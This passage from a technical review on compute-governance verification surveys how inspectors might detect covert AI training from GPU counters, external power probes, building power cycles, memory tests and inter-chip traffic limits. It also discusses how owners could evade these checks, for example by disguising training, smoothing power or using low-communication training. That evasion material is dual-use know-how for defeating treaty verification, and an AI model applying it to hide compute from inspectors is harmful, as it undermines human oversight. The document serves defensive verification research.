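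In practice, training and inference often do differ in power draw. Decode leaves much of the arithmetic hardware waiting for memory, and Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. But this reflects how companies usually serve models, and an inference job could physically use a chip as hard as training does. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that involved no training, and 101 of them (35.3%) had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Prefill on small language models matched training almost exactly. They conclude from this that a classifier needs patterns over time. They also speculate that energy may become a more important clue as the classifier improves, although the forest that separates training from inference in their recommended design doesn't receive average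 power.

The energy a chip has used puts an upper limit on the number of tokens it can have trained on. If inspectors also had a reliable count of the tokens served to users, they could estimate the energy needed to serve them and see how much remained for anything else. The token count would have to come from serving records, since NVML doesn't provide one. Scher and Thiergart propose the same kind of accounting for chip-hours.

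### When few chips are training

A false-positive rate of 3.06% causes trouble if training is as rare as in the earlier example of 10,000 jobs. Suppose that a cloud company checks one window on each of 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training:

- True alarms: 98.9% of 100 chips, or about 99.
- False alarms: 3.06% of 9,900 chips, or about 303.
- Precision: 99 out of 402, or about 25%.

Three out of four alarms are false, although the same classifier had a precision of 97.4% in the main test. Precision is lower here because only 1% of the chips are training, compared with about 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs. To reach 90% precision while still catching 99 of the training chips, the classifier could wrongly flag only 11 of the other 9,900. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly one twenty-eighth of the published rate.

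One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the probability threshold at which the classifier flags a window. Rahman and Tajdari recommend this for cloud companies that don't want to bother honest customers, while a regulator looking for covert training might accept more false alarms to miss less. But a higher threshold also lowers recall, and the published rates are for only one threshold.

The 3.06% rate may not hold in a real data centre either, because it comes from fewer than 60 distinct workloads that weren't training. A cloud company's customers run far more varied programs, and the rate could be higher or lower depending on how many of those programs resemble training.

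### Checking more than once

A monitor that reads every chip continuously has many chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. If it classified one window every 30 seconds, it would raise about 870,000 false flags a day across the 9,900 chips in the example, so nobody would want to investigate each one.

Suppose the company instead takes three windows from each chip and raises an alarm only if the classifier flags all three. If its errors are random, so that a mistake on one window makes a mistake on the next no more likely, the false-positive rate falls to 0.0306³, or about 0.003%. The cost in recall is small. But if the errors come from particular jobs that the classifier misreads every time, the same 303 chips set off the alarm again:

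| | One window | Three windows, random errors | Three windows, same jobs misread every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| False alarms | 303 | 0.3 | 303 |
| Precision | 25% | 99.7% | 25% |

Some of the errors are probably random, but two signs suggest that many belong to particular jobs. One is that longer windows hardly help. Rahman and Tajdari found 98.15% accuracy with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 to 120 seconds. If the errors were random noise, averaging the data in a 120-second window, which is 24 times as long, should remove nearly all of them, but more than half remain.

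The other sign is the margin on the main result, reported as plus or minus 0.84 percentage points. If this is the spread between the five test groups, it is too large for random errors. Each group contained about 5,300 windows, so random errors would make the groups differ by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The groups would differ more if the classifier got some runs wrong from start to finish.

Checking many windows can help more with disguised training. If the 43% detection rate for the hardest family applies to each window separately, the classifier would flag about 51 of the 120 windows in an hour of such training, compared with about 4 for an ordinary job. An inspector could then find the disguised job by counting flags. This fails if the rate is 43% because the classifier always catches some versions of the disguise and always misses others.

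In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a rule of this kind with an external probe on a single GPU. The monitor raised an alarm only when it flagged three out of five successive windows, and produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The same rate across 10,000 chips would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate reliably.

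Inspectors can also compare chips with one another. A large training run keeps hundreds or thousands of chips working together, so it should set off alarms across a whole cluster, while random errors would be scattered. But a big inference service also runs the same software on many chips, so if the classifier misreads that service, the false alarms will be grouped together too.

### More detailed counters

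Repeating a measurement can't separate two jobs whose readings look alike, but more detailed readings might. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why code is slow. The tool measures each kernel separately. A kernel is one of the small programs that a GPU runs in sequence, such as a single matrix multiplication. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* used 24 of these measurements to tell families of inference workloads apart with 87% to 93% accuracy.

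sept-usc's *Wave*, the code that accompanies the paper, checks claims about a model's size. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication and the data it loads depend on the model's dimensions, so the program can work backwards from the readings to see which model sizes would fit. This could help a customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the provider is running a smaller one. The tests included claimed minimum sizes 25% below the real size, which the program should accept, and 25% above it, which it should reject.

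According to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting this much detail adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between two and nine minutes. No company could monitor a commercial service continuously in this way, though an inspector might still use the method on an occasional sample. Wave distinguishes between kinds of inference, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the training detector's 98.2%.

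*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes building checks into the GPU to detect tampering with the programs it runs, and reports an average slowdown of 4.6%. A similar design might reduce the slowdown from detailed workload monitoring enough to make it practical, but only on new chips.

### No agents in the test data

None of these studies tested an agent loop, in which a model calls tools and uses the results. Tang and colleagues had only training jobs. The Wave code's test of minimum model size generates two tokens, one in prefill and one in decode. Of Rahman and Tajdari's 352 inference runs, 264 used language models, including Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3, but their list includes no agent loops. They also name serving many users at once, which is how commercial services normally work, as a gap in their tests.

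Their classifier has no label for agents, so at best it could label an agent's model calls as inference. It is not known whether it would do even that. An agent running alone on a chip alternates between bursts of computation and pauses while its tools run. Because the classifier uses rhythm and idle time, it might mistake some agents for training. But irregular pauses could also make agents easy to recognise as inference. Testing this would take fairly little work, because the researchers have released their code and would only need to add recordings of agents at work.

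The labels also assume that each job is either training or inference, an assumption that reinforcement learning breaks by doing both.

### Can inspectors trust the readings?

A classifier is only as reliable as the readings it receives. A cloud company watching a customer can manage this problem as long as it controls the host computer. The problem is much more serious for a regulator checking a company that owns its chips, because the readings pass through software the owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. A better classifier wouldn't help, because its input would still be false.

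Rahman and Tajdari accept this objection and make their results for such owners conditional on three safeguards:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get the counter values from a source that the owner's software can't alter, such as a secure area at the boundary of the chip's firmware.
- **Signed telemetry.** A key stored in the hardware signs the readings, so nobody can swap in another job's readings on the way to the inspector. Each set of readings is also tied to a number used only once, which makes an old recording useless.
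- **Secure boot.** The machine starts only approved monitoring software, and attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the hardware about the software it is running, confirms this to the inspector. Otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels every job as inference.

All of these safeguards have to work at once. A signature doesn't show that a reading is genuine if software can change the reading before the hardware signs it, and even genuine readings don't help if the owner has replaced the classifier.

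Rahman and Tajdari don't build these safeguards, but describe building them as the field's next problem. Some of the parts exist in commercial security features, but Ansari lists tamper-resistant attestation among the mechanisms that still need research. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) thinks trusted execution environments could be a robust way to monitor AI. These are protected areas of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. She thinks it isn't clear, however, whether the security assumptions behind them are acceptable. Even perfect signatures would protect a reading only after the chip had taken it, so an owner with physical access might still interfere with the sensors themselves.

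Power readings can be inaccurate even when nobody has tampered with them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that NVIDIA specifies an accuracy of within 5% only for Fermi and Kepler chips, which date from the early 2010s, and gives no accuracy for the total-energy counter on the A100's processor. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings from one desktop GPU against a meter at the wall socket. In a line fitted to the measurements from ordinary jobs, the meter reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt in the NVML reading, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The match was close on average, but single measurements were typically 38 watts off the line. Errors of this size matter less for a classifier that looks for patterns than for an inspector who is adding up energy.

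Some researchers have looked for measurements that don't require trusted counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the chip timed tasks, such as large matrix multiplications that use its full capacity. The time these take is highly reproducible on the GPU itself, and would be hard to match by sending the work to a smaller chip or a remote data centre. A late answer could indicate that the chip is busy with something else, though not what that work is. Inspectors could also bypass the owner's software by measuring the chip's power supply with their own probe.

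## Classifying workloads from power measured outside the chip

If an inspector measures a GPU's power with a probe around its power cable, the owner can't supply invented or replayed readings, as long as nobody tampers with the probe. The owner still chooses which programs the chip runs, so they can change the readings, but only by changing the computation.

### Recording one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a long, thin coil of wire that closes into a loop around the cable. When the current in the cable changes, the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the coil, which electronics convert into a record of the current. The coil doesn't touch the circuit, so an inspector can fit it to an existing machine. Rogowski coils don't respond to steady current, and this one covered frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it recorded how the current fluctuated but not how much the chip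 drew on average.

They attached the coil to the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings a second. Of these, 170 came from inference and 510 from training, including LoRA, on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, random-number generation and an idle chip. Except in some training runs, each model used the same batch size for training and inference, so batch size gave the classifier little help.

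Their classifier was a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal's power divides among frequencies, and the rest describe how the current rises and falls over time. On models left out of its training data, it reached 97% accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.955. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

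Macro-averaging means calculating F1 separately for training, inference and non-AI work, then averaging the three scores equally. This is useful here because 55% of the traces came from training. A classifier that labeled every trace "training" would be 55% accurate, but its macro-averaged F1 would be only 0.24.

The inference traces contained only forward passes over whole prompts, as in prefill, and no decoding. This made the test harder in one way, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. But the traces don't include a chatbot writing an answer or an agent calling tools.

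### Why the optimizer update stands out

Forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimizer update does little arithmetic but reads and rewrites a lot of memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

The signal from the power cable drops briefly when training updates the model's weights, because the arithmetic units have to wait for memory. Inference has no such update, so the dip is good evidence of training. For example, suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and uses the Adam optimizer with two bytes for every number. For each weight, the chip reads the weight, its gradient and two running averages, then writes back everything except the gradient. This moves 14 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes in total. An H200 can move at most about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so the update takes at least 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic alone, at around a dozen operations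 per weight, would take only a millisecond or two.

These timings also help explain why the useful signal is at low frequencies. A training step in these tests took around a second and an update lasts tens of milliseconds, both far longer than the 50 microseconds a 20 kHz signal takes to repeat. Gargiulo and Kulp found that typically more than 98% of the signal's power was below 20 kHz in every phase, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. When they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. An inspector may therefore be able to use much cheaper equipment than they did.

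### Disguised training and unfamiliar recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises. For the other, the 95% interval for the detection rate across the seventeen models was 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that checks for a single optimizer dip anywhere in the trace raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

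They chose the rule's threshold so that it produced no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, it did produce extra false alarms. They had also trained their classifier on every model, but not on the disguise under test, so these rates don't cover an unfamiliar disguise on an unfamiliar model.

All these results come from one chip, and every training trace contained at least one full optimizer update. The researchers shortened the training step for some models so it would fit into five seconds. A larger run might go longer between updates, so a short recording could miss the dip.

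The published classifiers did much worse when Kimpson tested them on new recordings from an H200, made with the same type of probe. The version trained only on ordinary jobs wrongly flagged 2.4% of permitted prefill, but completely missed one of three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference. The version also trained on disguised jobs detected all three, but labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. An inspector couldn't use that version on a commercial service, because every chatbot does prefill.

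Kimpson sampled the current at a lower rate than in the original recordings, without the filter that normally removes frequencies too high for that rate, and ran a much smaller model of 168 million parameters. The poor results show that 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models doesn't guarantee good results with a different recording set-up, though they don't show that the original classifier fails on all new data.

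### Comparing current with declared work

Kimpson proposes avoiding this problem by recording each permitted workload on the owner's chip and raising an alarm when later measurements differ. The method needs no examples of training. On one GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted inference, typically within 3 seconds.

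The monitor's low false-alarm rate is only limited reassurance, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the time counted as permitted work and was decoding for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during decoding, but Kimpson estimates that the false-alarm rate there could still be as high as 6.3 an hour.

An alarm means only that the chip did something its owner hadn't declared. The alarm was on almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, so inspectors would still have to find out what caused each alarm. The owner would also have to declare every kind of workload, which is much easier for someone running one small model than for a company serving dozens of models to changing numbers of users. Recordings from a single day weren't enough. In one small check, a monitor that relied on them raised alarms on 29% of the same decoding work on other days.

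The recordings are also a weak point. If inspectors forget to record a permitted workload, they will usually notice because the monitor will raise constant alarms when it runs. But if the owner runs training while inspectors are making the recordings, the monitor can learn to accept it and later miss hidden training with no sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training jobs. These jobs have to closely resemble the permitted work, because a monitor can catch ordinary training but miss a better-hidden run.

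### What a probe could give away

Owners have good reason to object to detailed probes. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2022 work that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around the GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical emissions to recover model weights, or to reconstruct users' text from how a mixture-of-experts model routes its tokens. Some of these attacks pick up electromagnetic signals at a distance, so an antenna beside the rack raises the same concern.

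A probe that can help enforce a treaty could therefore also help someone steal a model. To reduce this risk, an inspector might sample more slowly or use a sealed device that releases only the classifier's answer. Gargiulo and Kulp showed that their classifier doesn't need the full sampling rate, but they didn't test whether slower recordings would hide a model's structure. A meter on a whole rack or building reveals less about any one chip and is much easier to install than thousands of separate probes.

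### From one chip to a building

Identifying training from a building's meter relies on a different sign. When many chips train one model, they all compute for a while and then all exchange gradients, waiting for the slowest to finish. The whole cluster's power falls during each exchange and then rises again. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, reports that an H100's power drops by 80% within milliseconds during these exchanges. For 50,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each, that would be a swing of 28 megawatts.

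These swings are large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. Suppose 1,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt. If they vary in step, the total varies by 1,000 kilowatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total varies by only about 32 kilowatts, or the square root of 1,000 times one server's variation. A large training run therefore stands out more as the meter covers more of its servers, while the variations from many unrelated inference requests mostly cancel out.

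In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a small scale. They recorded power ten times a second on servers with four H100s each. When they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on 2 to 16 servers, the variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when servers work in step. They used the machines' own power readings, so they didn't test whether an independent meter would detect the pattern.

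The average level of power is less useful, because how close a building comes to its power limit depends on the particular jobs and how they overlap. According to Vercellino and colleagues, a 2023 study of Microsoft's data centres called POLCA found that training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with 21% for inference. But when Vercellino and colleagues used their own measurements to simulate whole buildings, they found the opposite. A centre running training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at 73% of its rated power, while one serving a language model peaked at 80%.

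Aggregation also hides small jobs. A fine-tuning run on eight GPUs that each swing by 500 watts would change the power of a 10-megawatt building by only 0.04%. Averaging over time removes even more detail, and the simulations' one-minute steps were too coarse to show a cycle that repeats every second. The remaining pattern is mostly a daily rhythm, as people send more requests or submit more jobs during the day. Both simulated buildings had this rhythm, but it faded in both when the servers were nearly always busy.

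### Finding the training cycle

A faster meter might detect the cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for the cycle and tested it on simulated power readings. The main difficulty is that the cycle's frequency drifts as chips heat up or networks become congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cycle but only 23% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.4 Hz.

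Their detector follows the frequency as it moves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. It then looks for the best path through the frames:

score = average strength of the signal along the path − a penalty for each change in frequency

A training run whose frequency drifts leaves a strong signal along a smooth path, so it scores highly. Random fluctuations may be strong at different frequencies from one frame to the next, but a path that follows them incurs large penalties. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs.

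The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, a one-second cycle contributes the same amount to every reading and disappears. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day of monitoring. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

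These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no real traces to check it against. Servers that do only prefill, or that process large batches of text offline, might produce a regular cycle and cause false alarms. A permitted fine-tuning job would also produce a regular cycle. The detector would miss training that doesn't run in synchronised steps, or whose cycle lies outside the range it searches.

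Grid operators are also interested in this signal. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) describes a small classifier that compares power readings from several sites to detect whether their loads vary together. It worked on a simulated grid. A similar comparison might help inspectors notice a training run spread over several buildings, if the training is synchronized across them.

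### Smoothing power for the grid

The power swings that help a detector also make it harder for the electricity grid to balance supply and demand. According to *EasyRider*, some new data-centre projects have failed to win approval because of these swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations that could lead to limits on how much a site's power may oscillate when it connects to the grid. Many operators will therefore want or have to smooth their power, even if they aren't trying to hide their workloads.

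One method fills the gaps between bursts of useful work with pointless computation. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that engineers training the Llama models built a setting for this after seeing power swings of tens of megawatts. At gigawatt scale, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar system for NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Operators can turn it on with a single setting, and its filler programs avoid the chip's main memory to minimize interference with training.

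NVIDIA built smoothing into its next system, the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes three parts:

- A power cap rises gradually at the start of a job, so the rack doesn't jump straight to full power.
- Capacitors in the power supplies charge when the GPUs need little power and discharge when they need more.
- A "GPU burn" feature keeps a chip drawing power when its work pauses. If the work doesn't resume, the feature lowers the power slowly.

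Operators can adjust the minimum power and how quickly power falls. Wang (2025), in *Is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 Power Shelf the Answer to AI's Grid Strain?*, reports that the system can lower peak demand by up to 30%.

Evening out a one-second power cycle takes little energy storage. If 72 GPUs each drop by 700 watts for 0.3 seconds, the capacitors have to absorb no more than about 15 kilojoules, roughly a quarter of the energy in a phone battery, though they have to absorb and release it very quickly. *EasyRider* goes further and turns a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A building's meter would then register almost none of the cycle that Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs.

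How much power smoothing hides from an inspector depends on where the meter is. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Starts to Tackle GPU Power Smoothing with the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* compares the same training software on the GB200 and the GB300. The power going from the supplies to the chips looks similar, but the power coming in from the building is much flatter on the GB300. A probe on the chip's side of the capacitors would therefore still record the swings. Kimpson and colleagues add that an inspector could meter the energy storage, because it has to charge and discharge in time with training. But when the storage is inside the rack, either method requires a meter close to the chips, which would give the owner more reason to worry about revealing secrets.

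Filler computation and GPU burn are harder to counter because they change the current at the chip itself. Both could hide the pauses for communication, and GPU burn could make an idle chip look busy. They might not hide the optimizer dip, since the chip is still working during an update, but a high enough minimum power might. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson both used an H200, which is older than the GB300, so their results don't settle this for the GB300.

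Energy storage can't hide the total energy a building uses over a day, but that total only loosely limits how much computing took place, because the energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage and on the precision and values of the numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* estimates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss on A100 chips. In the worst case, it is 116% of what the machine could do at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster, less precise number format. An actual test schedule hid at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors can also re-run the declared work and compare its energy use. GPU burn would make this accounting harder because it gives an owner an innocent explanation for energy that produced no declared results.

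## What memory use and traffic between chips reveal

Capacitors and filler computation can flatten a chip's power draw, but they don't change what training has to store or what chips have to send each other.

### Memory per parameter

In standard mixed-precision training, the chip does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers because that is faster. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, since a single update is often too small to register in 16 bits. With the Adam optimizer, this comes to 16 bytes per parameter, against 2 for 16-bit inference:

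| Stored for each parameter | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 bytes | none |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 bytes | none |
| Adam's running average of gradients | 4 bytes | none |
| Adam's running average of squared gradients | 4 bytes | none |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total for 70 billion parameters | 1,120 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |

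Activations come on top of the training figure, and the KV cache on top of the inference figure.

The total memory in use is a poor way to tell training from inference, despite the eightfold difference. Serving software usually fills spare memory with KV cache, because a larger cache lets it serve more users at once. On a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 of the 640 gigabytes, and the software can claim nearly all of the other 500 for the cache. NVML reports how much memory programs have claimed but not what they store in it, so a server whose memory is nearly full could be running either training or inference.

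Chips doing training may have less memory in use than chips doing inference, because training state can be divided among many chips. For example, 1,120 gigabytes of training state split evenly among 64 chips is 17.5 gigabytes per chip, not counting activations. If four chips serve the same model, each holds 35 gigabytes of weights.

LoRA narrows the gap further, because only the added weights need gradients and optimizer state. If it adds 350 million trainable parameters to the 70-billion-parameter model, they take 5.6 gigabytes, bringing the total to about 146 gigabytes instead of 140. Someone hiding a training run can also manipulate the memory reading directly. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises that included training with as little memory as possible and reserving memory in advance so that usage wouldn't grow in the usual way.

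Memory capacity is more useful than memory use because it rules out some jobs. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold the full training state of a model with more than 40 billion parameters unless the operator moves some of that state to the host computer and accepts slower training. The limit for 16-bit inference is 320 billion parameters. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which is too large to run at 16 bits on this server.

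### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

An inspector who doesn't trust the owner's memory readings could test the memory instead. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, which proposes giving chips timed tasks, describes such a test for cases where the inspector trusts neither the chip nor its host.

The inspector has the owner store a large block of random data in the chip's memory. At unpredictable times, the inspector sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both that number and data scattered throughout the block. If the owner has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch the data over the slower PCIe link, and the answer arrives late. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip pushed part of the block out of the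 chip's memory and visibly slowed the answers.

The block limits the memory available for other jobs. An 80-gigabyte H100 would have 20 gigabytes left, enough to run a 10-billion-parameter model at 16 bits or train one with 1.25 billion parameters. But honest users would also lose three-quarters of their memory.

Monfared and colleagues also designed three tests that measure competition for the chip's processing units:

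- **Hash puzzle.** The chip tries random inputs until one produces a hash below a target. Other work that uses its memory or general-purpose cores delays the answer.
- **Sequential task.** The chip performs a long chain of squarings. Each depends on the one before, so adding cores can't shorten the chain. This test responds mainly to load on the general-purpose cores.
- **Matrix puzzle.** The chip searches for a solution using large matrix multiplications. These run on its tensor cores, the units that do most of a language model's arithmetic.

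Language models running on the same chip delayed the answers to all three. In the hash and matrix puzzles, larger models caused longer delays.

None of the four tests classifies workloads, though they could help an inspector check a claim that a chip is idle. Rahman and Tajdari describe the work as a study of detecting training, but all the competing jobs were inference, so it doesn't show whether training would delay the answers differently. Monfared and colleagues didn't measure false-positive or false-negative rates.

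An owner with spare chips could also get around the tests. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences between GPU models to tie each answer to a particular model, but they accept that another GPU of the same model could answer. A hidden H100 could then solve the puzzles while the declared one ran training.

### How much data training has to exchange

Traffic between chips is more closely connected with training. In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the batch. The copies have to stay identical, so the chips average their gradients before every optimizer update, an operation called an all-reduce. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), which models the performance of AI clusters, places this operation in the backward pass and lists no data-parallel communication in the forward pass. Inference has only forward passes, so independent copies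 of a model serving different users exchange no gradients.

A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange the chips in a ring. With eight chips, each divides its gradients into eight pieces. For seven rounds, every chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values, until each chip holds the complete sum for one piece. Seven more rounds pass the completed pieces around the ring. Each chip has then sent 14 pieces, each an eighth of the gradients:

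data sent per chip = 2 × 7/8 × size of the gradients

For a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 14 gigabytes, or 24.5 gigabytes, per step and receives the same amount. If a step takes two seconds, each chip sends an average of about 12 gigabytes a second throughout the run.

Spreading the training state across chips makes training harder to detect from memory use but easier to detect from traffic, because the chips have to exchange more data. With a full copy of the training state, each chip in the example needs 112 gigabytes, not counting activations. Fully sharded training reduces this to 14 gigabytes by giving each chip an eighth of the state. The chips then have to collect the missing weights from one another for the forward pass, usually collect them again for the backward pass, and combine the gradients. Each of these three operations sends 7/8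 of 14 gigabytes per chip, for a total of about 36.8 gigabytes per chip per step.

The operator can reduce the average traffic by processing several batches before each exchange. With ten batches, the same 24.5 gigabytes would be spread over 20 seconds, an average of about 1.2 gigabytes a second. That is still a lot of traffic, and each update would use ten times as much training data, which isn't always efficient.

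An inspector's ability to measure traffic between chips depends on where the chips are. Eight chips in one machine normally exchange gradients over NVLink, which equipment outside the machine can't observe. *LLMPrism* (2025), a tool for diagnosing faults on training platforms, can't observe this traffic either. It uses about a minute of network traffic to work out which GPUs belong to the same job. It groups any two GPUs that communicate, then merges groups that overlap. An inspector could use this method to estimate the size of a job without reading its data. But the method was made for platforms where customers train models, and a model served across several machines would also form a group, so grouping alone wouldn't distinguish training from serving.

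Inside a machine, software could count NVLink traffic directly. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding this counter, which is available through another NVIDIA monitoring tool.

### Inference traffic that resembles training

A model too large for one chip generates heavy traffic between chips even when it is only answering requests. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of every layer, so the chips have to combine their partial results. They typically do this twice per layer with an all-reduce, the same operation that averages gradients in training.

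Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token between layers as 8,192 two-byte numbers. Each all-reduce covers about 16 kilobytes per token. With 160 all-reduces across eight chips, each chip sends about 4.6 megabytes per token. At 10,000 prompt tokens a second, this is 46 gigabytes a second, nearly four times as much as in the data-parallel training example. A rule that treated heavy all-reduce traffic as a sign of training would flag this server.

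Mixture-of-experts models add a different kind of traffic because their experts, the alternative blocks of weights within a layer, are often on different chips. Each token travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results come back. If a 16-kilobyte token goes to eight experts on other chips, it generates about 260 kilobytes of round-trip traffic per layer. This happens in both training and inference, and the pattern changes with the text because different tokens use different experts.

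Some services also run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the first machine must send the KV cache to the second. For the 13-billion-parameter model from the introduction, the cache for an 8,192-token prompt is 6.7 gigabytes. Four such prompts produce about 27 gigabytes of traffic, slightly more than a chip sends in one step of the gradient example. Newer models have smaller caches, but their prompts can be much longer.

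Some differences in traffic might still help a classifier. KV caches move mainly from prefill machines to decode machines, at times that depend on when users send requests. Gradient exchange goes both ways, involves every copy of the model, and repeats at each update with a volume that matches the model's size. Tensor parallelism involves many much smaller exchanges during each pass. An operator could obscure these patterns by splitting up the gradient exchange or adding dummy traffic to an inference service, and it isn't known how well a classifier would then perform in a commercial data centre.

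### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors may not need to recognise training traffic if they can restrict it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a pod would communicate at full speed, but special network equipment would limit traffic into and out of the pod. Inspectors would check this equipment in person and watch it with cameras, without needing to see any code.

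The limit works because text takes up very little space compared with gradients. Scher and Thiergart estimate both for Llama 3 405B:

- **Training.** Each pod sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average back. At two bytes per gradient, this is about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second.
- **Inference.** Scaling up from a test on 16 chips, a pod could process about 40,000 prompt tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 kilobytes a second.

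Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving text. A limit between the two requirements would let the pod serve text but slow ordinary data-parallel training across pods.

Low-communication training narrows the gap. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the total change in its weights. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a 150-million-parameter model trained with 500 steps between exchanges performed about as well as one trained the ordinary way. In another, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with 125 steps between exchanges performed slightly worse. They also cite a compression method that made gradients 117 times smaller in fine-tuning. They assume a developer could get a hundredfold reduction from each technique and combine the two, which would cut training traffic to 13.1 megabytes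 a second.

To make even this version about 100 times slower, they suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. That leaves little margin against further progress in low-communication training. If developers cut its traffic by another factor of 100, it would need 131 kilobytes a second and could run at almost full speed. Inspectors could then lower the limit, because text compresses well. At one bit per token, the pod's 40,000 tokens a second would need only 5 kilobytes a second.

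These are illustrative figures from 2024. Multiplying the two savings is also speculative, because the experiments used small models and the compression result came from fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this adjustment is a large source of error.

Developers could also try pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers of the model and sends its results to the next. If each token requires sending 5,000 two-byte numbers between pods, the limit allows 12.5 tokens a second. Even hundredfold compression would raise this to only 1,250 tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama 3's training.

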